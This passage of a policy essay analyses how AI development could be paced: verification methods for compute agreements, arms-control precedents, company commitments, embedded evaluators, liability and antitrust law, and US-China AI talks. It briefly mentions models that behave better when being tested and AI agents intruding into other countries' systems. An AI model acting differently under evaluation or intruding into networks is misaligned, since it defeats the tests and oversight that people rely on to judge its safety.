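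The model has only one round, so it leaves out secret cheating. Roussel and colleagues accept that a moratorium could be infeasible if the parties cannot verify that the others are complying. They cite *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin School.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

A state could remove most doubts about its conduct by letting a rival's inspectors go wherever they liked. States seldom do this because, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

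If inspection revealed nothing of military value, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would see any violation at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Because openness could remove the fear of cheating, explaining arms races also requires explaining why openness is dangerous.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes and also protected Saddam's life. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. That misreading contributed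 to the invasion of 2003.

Better-designed inspections can resolve the conflict between checking compliance and protecting military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed inspecting a single missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than endanger it, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

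AI is a difficult case. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states want to curb costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Checking what a data centre has computed could also expose models that a rival would like to steal.

### Ways of checking an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Each state would declare its large data centres and what it ran on them, and the others would check that the declarations were true and complete. A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected. If, for example, inspectors would detect a false record 90 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent, it would build a hidden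 data centre.

| Method | What it would detect | What it could miss | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chips missing from declared sites | Chips that never entered the register | Needs a register and inspections; chips already sold are a problem |
| Data-centre inspection | Hidden rooms, tampering, undeclared equipment | Unknown sites, work spread over many small sites, what the chips computed | Nuclear inspections offer a precedent |
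| Records made by the chips | Which code and data produced a model | Whatever a hacked chip leaves out | Partial versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps, power meters and reruns | False records and large undeclared jobs | Small jobs and skilful forgeries | Needs research, manufacture and installation |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Any violation that staff know about | Violations by a small, loyal group | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
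| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Well-guarded secrets | In use for other treaties; outsiders cannot easily check the evidence |

Inspectors can check for missing chips by sampling. If a state has diverted 1 per cent of a million registered chips, an inspector who asks to see 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling can't find chips that never entered the register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so a new register would start with a large backlog of unregistered chips.

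A chip's location doesn't show what it has computed. Chips could sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model, and security features could prevent a chip's owner from deleting certificates that would reveal a violation. Similar features have often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

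Separate devices would avoid some of these problems because engineers could design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips, though the most revealing taps would require redesigned networking hardware. Trusted computers could also rerun random segments of a declared training run to check that the results roughly match. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, 50 reruns would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. A cheat might still forge segments that pass this check. Power meters could show whether the chips had done more work than their owner declared, but a small job could fall within the margin of error.

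These designs could ease the conflict between inspection and security. A state would send its models and data to computers that both sides had secured, and the computers would output only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Like the missile sensor, they would confirm compliance without revealing much else. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Rival governments would find this much harder, because each would have to be sure that the other had not hidden spying equipment in the computers.

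Interviews and whistleblowing are more likely to expose a violation when many people work on a project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 300 people know of a violation and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 95 per cent. With ten people it is under 10 per cent. Governments can reduce the risk of exposure by vetting and watching the staff they trust with a secret. Automation will make interviews and whistleblowing less effective if it lets a few people do work that now takes hundreds.

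A check also has to work quickly. Even if annual interviews always exposed cheating, a rival could gain from it for up to twelve monthly rounds of the repeated game before being caught. Weekly power readings could reveal a large undeclared job much sooner, even if each reading was less conclusive.

Baker and colleagues think that several methods together could eventually give states confidence that rivals are complying, but that determined cheats will probably get around the technical methods until research advances considerably. Verification also gets harder as AI advances, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given capability. Checks on the largest projects could therefore delay the spread of a capability while defences are prepared, but could not prevent it indefinitely. They would also be of little use if the rule being checked were badly chosen.

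### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

The treaty provided for no inspections, so governments relied on spies and the press to detect violations. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was enough because battleships were huge and took years to build, usually in the open. A rival would notice a violation long before the ship could fight. Small excesses in tonnage could go unnoticed, but they mattered little.

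The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Such limits would have required inspections, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and conscription could quickly enlarge an army. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

The treaty limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, a gap that good monitoring could not close. Competition moved to cruisers until a further treaty, signed in London in 1930, restricted them too. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. This fits the repeated game, in which prompt detection sustains restraint only while both sides value future restraint enough. Japan's government no longer valued it enough, and it left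 openly.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

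The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Hundreds of people must have known enough to expose it, so estimates of how likely insiders are to reveal a violation can be far too high in a police state.

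The case supports Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspection. A laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon with much of the same equipment, so outsiders would have to look closely to tell which it was making. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would endanger biodefence work and trade secrets without reliably catching cheats.

The case fits the repeated game less well. The United States suspected Soviet cheating for years but did not resume making biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal. American restraint did not depend on Soviet restraint, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It also could not threaten retaliation in kind, which might have deterred the Soviet Union.

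### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production and use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols. They first planned to halve CFCs by the end of the century and later decided to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has joined the agreement, and countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances it originally covered.

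Members of the Montreal Protocol report their production, imports and exports each year, and scientists separately measure the gases in the air. Those measurements reveal no military secrets, so inspection hardly conflicts with security, but they take time to expose cheating. In 2018 a team led by the American government scientist Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

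Monitoring only partly explains this success. Thinning ozone was a shared hazard, but rich countries expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if others did not, because manufacturers were developing substitutes and the cuts would prevent many skin cancers. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile once enough others had joined, which turned the problem into something like a stag hunt.

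An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and Multilateral Fund more easily than its monitoring. CFCs spread through the atmosphere, where scientists in any country can measure them, but a secret training run leaves its main traces, such as power use and heat, at the site.

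## Coordination among firms

Firms are easier to check than states because outsiders can work inside their offices and courts can fine them. But checks matter only if they change what a firm gains by cutting safeguards. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a firm gains 2 points by cutting safeguards if its rival keeps them, and 1 point if its rival cuts them too. Companies and governments have tried to remove that gain with measures ranging from one firm's promise to binding law.

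### Promises by one firm or several

A firm that breaks a public promise loses some trust among customers, staff and officials. If that loss is worth less than 2 points, the firm still does better by breaking its promise when its rival holds back. A promise can be more effective in a stag hunt, where it may convince a rival that the firm will hold back too.

Several developers have made if-then commitments, which tie specific safeguards to specific capabilities. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who has since joined Anthropic, compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. This approach suits a field in which nobody yet knows the right safeguards, but a firm can also revise a promise because keeping it has become expensive.

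Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Because Amodei presents the company's recent measures as experiments, not permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*), rivals can't count on them.

A firm can also promise to show restraint if its rivals do. As in the repeated game, a rival that believes this promise expects that if it rushes, the firm will rush too. The promise fails if firms cannot see each other's work or if each waits for another to begin. It can also lower standards, for example when a firm reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival has done so.

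The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted to make such bargains possible. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not commit their companies to slow down. The letter later had 1,324 signatures, by Willison's account, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

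In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* led to a partial exchange of promises. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, but neither made a similar promise about speed. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that withheld them could still use its best models internally to build their successors, which was one of Amodei's main worries.

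### A common standard and the White House Accord

Amodei also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives an example of what developers might agree to. If a model could exploit software flaws at a certain rate, its maker would need specified safety certifications before developing it further.

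A common standard requires every firm to take the same precautions, so none falls behind its competitors by taking them. It also defines what counts as a breach. The standard achieves little if an important developer does not join, or if it only records what the firms already do.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the closest thing the United States has to a common standard. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The one-page text is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It provides for internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and board oversight.

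CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the signatories agreed on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. Because these standards are internal, the six companies could all meet the deadline with different levels of care. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply fully while still racing its competitors.

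### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator makes a breach more likely to be exposed. If a firm gains 2 points by cheating and exposure takes away 4, it can expect a net loss from cheating when the chance of exposure is above one half. Evaluators who stay all year can also spot cheating sooner than those who see only a finished model.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may ask for redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators with less access have less freedom to publish, and the biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs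 Anthropic's permission.

OpenAI's progress is less clear. That same month it dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. Whatever the reason, evaluators learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

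Critics doubt that evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a closer commercial tie to Anthropic. Anthropic pays it directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

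Six people also cannot read everything that a company of thousands produces. Suppose they can review 5 per cent of its safety decisions, chosen at random. If the company has cut corners in ten decisions, they have a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If it has done so in only one, the chance is 5 per cent, even if that decision matters greatly. Access to staff helps, because an employee can tell the reviewers where to look.

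Mowshowitz thinks companies have granted less access than they promised, partly because protecting their intellectual property makes full access expensive and awkward. Even full access would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test.

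Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Bank examiners sometimes fail even though they have legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The examiners had found many of the problems, but nobody had forced the bank to fix them in time.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens, so it reduces the expected gain from cutting safeguards. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, strengthened liability by barring developers and users of AI from arguing as a defense that the system acted autonomously.

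Liability deters a firm less when the harm exceeds what the firm could pay. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion plans a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $1 billion. It would not spend $5 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, although the safeguard would spare the public four times that in expected damage. Liability also does not remove the reward for being first, as Choi and colleagues found.

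Insurance can turn the possible cost of a future lawsuit into a premium that a firm pays this year. If safeguards cost $50 million and reduce the premium by $80 million, the firm has a reason to buy them even if its managers think an accident is unlikely. But insurers limit what they will pay, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

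The American nuclear industry has a stronger arrangement. After a serious accident at one plant, the operators of all the others must contribute to compensation, up to a legal limit. Each company can lose money through another's carelessness, so it has a reason to watch its competitors. With a similar pool, AI developers would all see the cost of a shared hazard before a disaster, though this pool could also run out.

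### Binding law

A law can impose a penalty larger than the gain from rushing, and it applies to firms that would never have volunteered. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Illinois has added an audit requirement through SB 315.

An audit can catch a developer that does not follow its published procedure, but it is less useful if that procedure is undemanding. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law separate from its own safety policy, and fears that firms will submit one document to satisfy the law and actually follow another.

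The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a firm's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

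For a firm with $50 billion of turnover, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. If releasing a model early is worth $500 million to that firm, a single Californian fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The maximum European fine would deter it if the firm thought the chance of paying was more than one in three. The Commission has less power over a model that a company uses only internally and never sells in Europe.

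In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes an American law that would require developers to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, to give embedded evaluators access, and to submit to tests by an agency or licensed third parties. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. They would also set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching improvements in safety, though Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for them.

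The most novel part of the proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much more capable model to improve the next one, except on safety. If every generation has to help build its successor, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, even if AI could design each successor overnight. A 60-day wait allows about six, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow about 26. The rule would therefore have little effect on the pace of development while people still do most of the research, but would slow it much more once AI does most of it.

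Congress has not passed such a law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a stricter one, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### How competition law treats an agreement to slow down

American firms that agreed to slow down could break the Sherman Act, which forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts judge most agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal in themselves. Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could fall into the second group, where a safety justification is unlikely to make it lawful.

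In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it said, low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

Judges have good reason to distrust such arguments, since rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

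Much useful cooperation is legally safer than an agreement on the pace of development. Each firm can admit evaluators without any agreement with its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, including some unflattering to each company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Firms can also fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages if the partners notify the government, but Holland & Knight thinks the Act would only partly protect agreements on pacing.

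An exemption for pacing would have to let rivals agree on the size and timing of training runs and on how much they use AI in their own research, and let them exchange enough information to check compliance. Firms could use the same information to divide the market, so a sensible exemption would put a public agency in charge of the talks, forbid discussion of prices, customers and wages, admit new entrants on equal terms, and expire unless renewed. One precedent is a 2020 agreement, sponsored by the US government under the Defense Production Act, that let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

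A regulator could slow the whole industry without any private agreement. If a law barred every developer from using a new model in research for 60 days, each would be obeying the law. Companies can lobby jointly for such a rule, because American courts generally protect joint appeals to government even when they would hurt rivals. An informal deal with a regulator offers companies less legal protection. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had accepted California's emissions targets, although it closed the case the next year without action.

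### Would pacing create a cartel?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit established developers at the expense of newcomers. Joint restraint could be profitable even if AI were harmless. In Tullock's investment contest, each of the five firms could expect a much larger profit if they all cut their spending together. A slowdown also preserves the leader's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

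Regulation can unintentionally favour large firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) found that a week after Europe's data protection law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and concentration among those suppliers had risen by 17 per cent.

Supporters of pacing reply that the rules can spare small firms. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 covers only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These thresholds would exempt most start-ups but would not protect one that had just crossed them. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a firm with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent of it on compliance, while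 a firm with $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent.

The cartel objection is very strong against a private agreement in which the leading firms choose the pace. It is weaker against thresholds set by a public agency, since these would restrict the leading firm first. But the agency could serve the incumbents or abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could halt a model. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing firms to appeal to the courts would partly address this.

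### Would others catch up?

Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In September he had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A delay that long would let Chinese developers reach that capability first if they kept their present speed. Many of them also release open models, which cannot be recalled by law.

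How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. If American firms were nine months ahead and cut their speed by a quarter while Chinese firms carried on as before, the lead would last three years. Halving their speed would shorten that to 18 months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up a sixth of a nine-month lead.

Amodei would combine pacing with tighter chip controls and stronger protection against copying of American models. Mowshowitz adds that a developer that can approach the frontier may be much less able to advance it. If Chinese firms advance partly by learning from American models, a slower frontier would slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. The evidence therefore supports a delay of months much better than a delay of years that only American firms observe.

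### Do voluntary rules have any force?

Critics can find plenty of evidence in earlier promises. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found better testing for flaws but no meaningful transparency or accountability. A researcher who reviewed the companies' replies could not tell whether they would have made the same improvements anyway. Leading developers also promised to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models. According to Haven's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given access before release.

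After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, chemical companies created a safety programme called Responsible Care, which for years had no penalties for members that broke its rules. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other firms did. Joining may have allowed careless companies to benefit from the reputation of careful ones.

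American nuclear operators did better after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when they set up an institute that inspects every plant and reports the ratings to the companies' chief executives. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute's success partly to the operators' belief that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and partly to a government regulator that could close a plant if the institute failed to persuade its operator.

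AI developers face a similar shared hazard, but no American regulator has a comparable general power to stop them. Their voluntary rules can still gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives the public about its safety practices, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks of a kind that several had first written voluntarily. Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

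## Coordination among states

A law can restrain every developer in one country and still leave a foreign government free to race. Restraining both requires an agreement between states, and these agreements vary greatly in how much they require of each state.

| Form of coordination | What each state gives up | Danger it reduces | United States and China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Some secrecy about its own accidents | An accident that looks like an attack | Agreed in principle |
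| Shared testing methods | Some knowledge of its models' weaknesses | Disagreement about how dangerous models are | American officials expected an exchange |
| Rules on use | Some speed in war | Automated escalation and machine errors | An American claim of a spoken agreement |
| Limits on capability | The chance of a decisive lead | The race itself | Outside proposals only |
| Common institution | Control over part of its AI industry | The race, and later disputes about the rules | Outside proposals only |

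The forms of coordination near the top are easier to agree on, but they barely affect the race, because two states with an excellent hotline could still build superintelligence as fast as they can.

### Warning a rival about an accident

The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how, if AI agents from the United States or China broke into a power company in the other country, either government would assure the other that the incident was not a deliberate attack.

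A phone call from a rival government is limited evidence that an intrusion was accidental, because an attacker could make the same call to gain time. In an invented example, the victim's government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Its rival would call to explain after 90 per cent of accidents and 50 per cent of deliberate attacks, so a call lowers the estimate only to 19 per cent. If the rival also hands over the agents' logs and a way to shut them down, which it would do after 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, the estimate falls to about 5 per cent.

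Once a hotline exists, silence also counts as evidence. In the first version of the example, the estimate rises to 68 per cent if nobody calls. This is a problem because a government cannot report an accident it does not know about, and OpenAI did not acknowledge its part in the Hugging Face attack until five days after the victim disclosed it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American broadcaster, that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents to each other, and probably employ technical staff for this.

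Experts disagree about where that threshold should lie. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into the Australian health database would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it makes each government reveal more about its developers' failures.

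The United States and China have had trouble with hotlines before. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, Chinese officials did not answer the US ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore calls for a "habit of talking" before a crisis comes.

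### Sharing tests

In a speech on 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Pacing is hard to sustain when governments disagree about the hazard, and common tests could reduce that disagreement. If two governments ran the same test and saw the same model break into the same kind of network, their estimates of the hazard should move closer together, though they might still disagree about what to do.

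A good test of a dangerous skill also shows developers what to train for, so states could share methods and keep the questions secret. They could, for example, compare ways to detect a model that behaves better when it is being tested. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, suggested that the two governments also discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would move them from shared methods to shared requirements.

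### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither country was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, but it gave later talks something to build on.

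The next AI talks took place under President Trump, as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places them in the eighth round of economic consultations, in September 2026. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. This arrangement involves senior officials on both sides, but it could also turn AI safety into leverage in disputes over tariffs and chips. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

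Bessent announced that the United States and China had agreed on an emergency line for AI incidents. On 24 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm this, and its spokesman referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Beijing publicly confirmed the American claim two days later, when Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round in November.

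Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, at a summit of Pacific economies (APEC). According to AsiaOne, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This second statement is narrower because it covers only large operations, not every military decision that AI makes.

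Beijing has not publicly confirmed this military rule. According to its account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the rule was also absent from every written statement released after the talks. Xi may well have agreed to it in conversation, but a spoken understanding that only one side describes is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, although it would cover far more.

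*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the rule would work. It might allow a commander to approve a whole operation in advance, or it might require approval for each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer with only seconds to approve a target would still formally count as human involvement.

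In the same week, Trump told the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, but also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He told a press conference that the two countries would jointly introduce certain safety measures, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. These remarks are compatible if he rejects rules made by international bodies but accepts deals with Beijing. That reading fits a February 2026 vote in which the United States was one of only two countries to oppose the membership of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which has no power to regulate.

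Xi's call for coordination is also partly self-interested. At the same summit, he urged governments to keep trade and technology development open, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). China would gain a great deal if the United States relaxed its chip controls.

United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Expectations were modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

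### Negotiating over autonomous weapons

Most other governments have worked in larger groups to try to write rules on military AI. The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to A News. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross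 regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding instrument. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. That majority could not decide the matter in Geneva, because the convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision. If each of 120 states independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 9 per cent. In practice governments follow one another, so the odds are better, but drafters still have to satisfy the most reluctant member.

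Some of the reluctant members are major military powers. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has generally preferred guidelines to a treaty. China has supported a ban, but with a definition so narrow that it would cover little besides weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Leaving the instrument's legal force open probably made agreement possible, and it postpones the main dispute for two years.

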